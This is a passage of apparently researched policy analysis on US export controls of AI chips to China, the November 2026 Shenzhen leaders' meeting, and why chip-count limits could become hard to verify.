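On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States had also just signed an agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked whether this would affect the summit, a Chinese spokeswoman said that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The leaders were friendly in Shenzhen but left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

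Bessent saw no contradiction between the two policies, saying that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". The policies can coexist, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline while building thousands of missiles. Chip controls also appeal to a government that expects China to cheat, because it can enforce them without relying on a Chinese promise. But to Chinese leaders who already fear falling permanently behind, the controls are stronger evidence of American aims than anything Bessent says about shared risks.

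The controls may also make a future limit harder to verify. The United States can keep a fairly good count of the chips American companies sell openly to China, but it knows much less about smuggled chips and those China makes for itself. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, an agreement based on counting chips would depend on records that only China has.
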